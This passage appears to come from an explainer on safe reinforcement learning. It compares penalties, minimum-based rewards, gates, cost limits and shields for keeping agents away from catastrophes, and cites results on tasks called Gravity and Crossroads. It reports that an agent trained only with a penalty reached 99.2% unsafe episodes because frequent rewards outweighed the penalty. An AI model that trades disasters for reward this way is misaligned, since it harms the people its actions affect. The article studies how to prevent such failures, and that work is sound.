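| Training | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
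|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, no shield | 30.35 | 99.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Adaptive shield | 8.27 | 3.9% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

Brorholt and colleagues explain that the frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. The discount factor of 0.9 probably made this worse by reducing the weight of distant penalties. A larger penalty might have worked better, so these results don't show that shields outperform every penalty.

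The shield's caution was expensive in Gravity. A shield with the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 at nearly the same risk, so more than half of the lost reward came from having to estimate them. (The loss from 30.35 to 8.27 is about 22 points, and the better shield recovers 11.6 of them.)

The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In Crossroads, shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, while those that looked 100 steps ahead blocked it. In Gravity, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. In a third task, avoiding another aircraft, 8.3% of episodes were still unsafe with the standard settings. The shield evaluates each state separately, without counting the risk the agent has already taken, so small permitted risks can add up to more than 5%.

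If the probabilities must be learned, the agent may again have to fail before it knows what to avoid. Suppose the data so far put an action's risk somewhere between 10% and 30%, and the designer allows 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that might show it is safe. An optimistic shield allows it and may cause an accident. Brorholt and colleagues use the cautious version by default, but 5% of the time the agent picks an action at random, unrestricted by the shield, so it can still learn about blocked actions.

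### What each rule requires

The rules differ in what an agent can learn from a failed episode and in how much the designer has to know in advance.

| Rule | What a failed episode teaches | Can progress pay for a disaster? | What the designer must know or supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with a penalty | Something about every step | Yes, if the penalty is too small | A large enough penalty |
| Minimum | Which step was worst | No, if the scorer recognises the disaster | An accurate step scorer and a reward for finishing |
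| Gate | Nothing from step rewards while closed | Yes, if the final check misses the disaster | A final check that detects damage |
| Cost with a limit | Something about every step, for both reward and cost | Only up to the limit | What counts as harm and how often it is acceptable |
| Shield | Something about every step the agent takes | Only through actions the shield allows | Which actions can lead to harm, and how likely it is |

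How much the designer knows beforehand often depends on the kind of catastrophe. The designer of a software agent can identify the command that deletes a database and block it from the start, without waiting for an accident or estimating probabilities. A robot's falls are harder to list because the same movement can be safe on one surface and fatal on another, so the designer usually has to let a simulated robot fall and use the results to learn a cost function or a shield.

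Dangerous commands may not need to be blocked during training if the agent runs in isolation. Sun and colleagues let their software agent run such commands and deal with the consequences, since each attempt runs in a separate container. The agent therefore experiences harm that a shield would have prevented. But their reward did not directly penalize damage, so the agent could learn from that experience only if the damage stopped it from submitting a fix or passing the tests.

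An agent trained behind a shield that always blocks an action never sees what that action would have done, so its estimate for the action may be badly wrong. If the shield is removed after training, the agent could act on that error, so the designer has to keep the shield in place for as long as the agent is in use.
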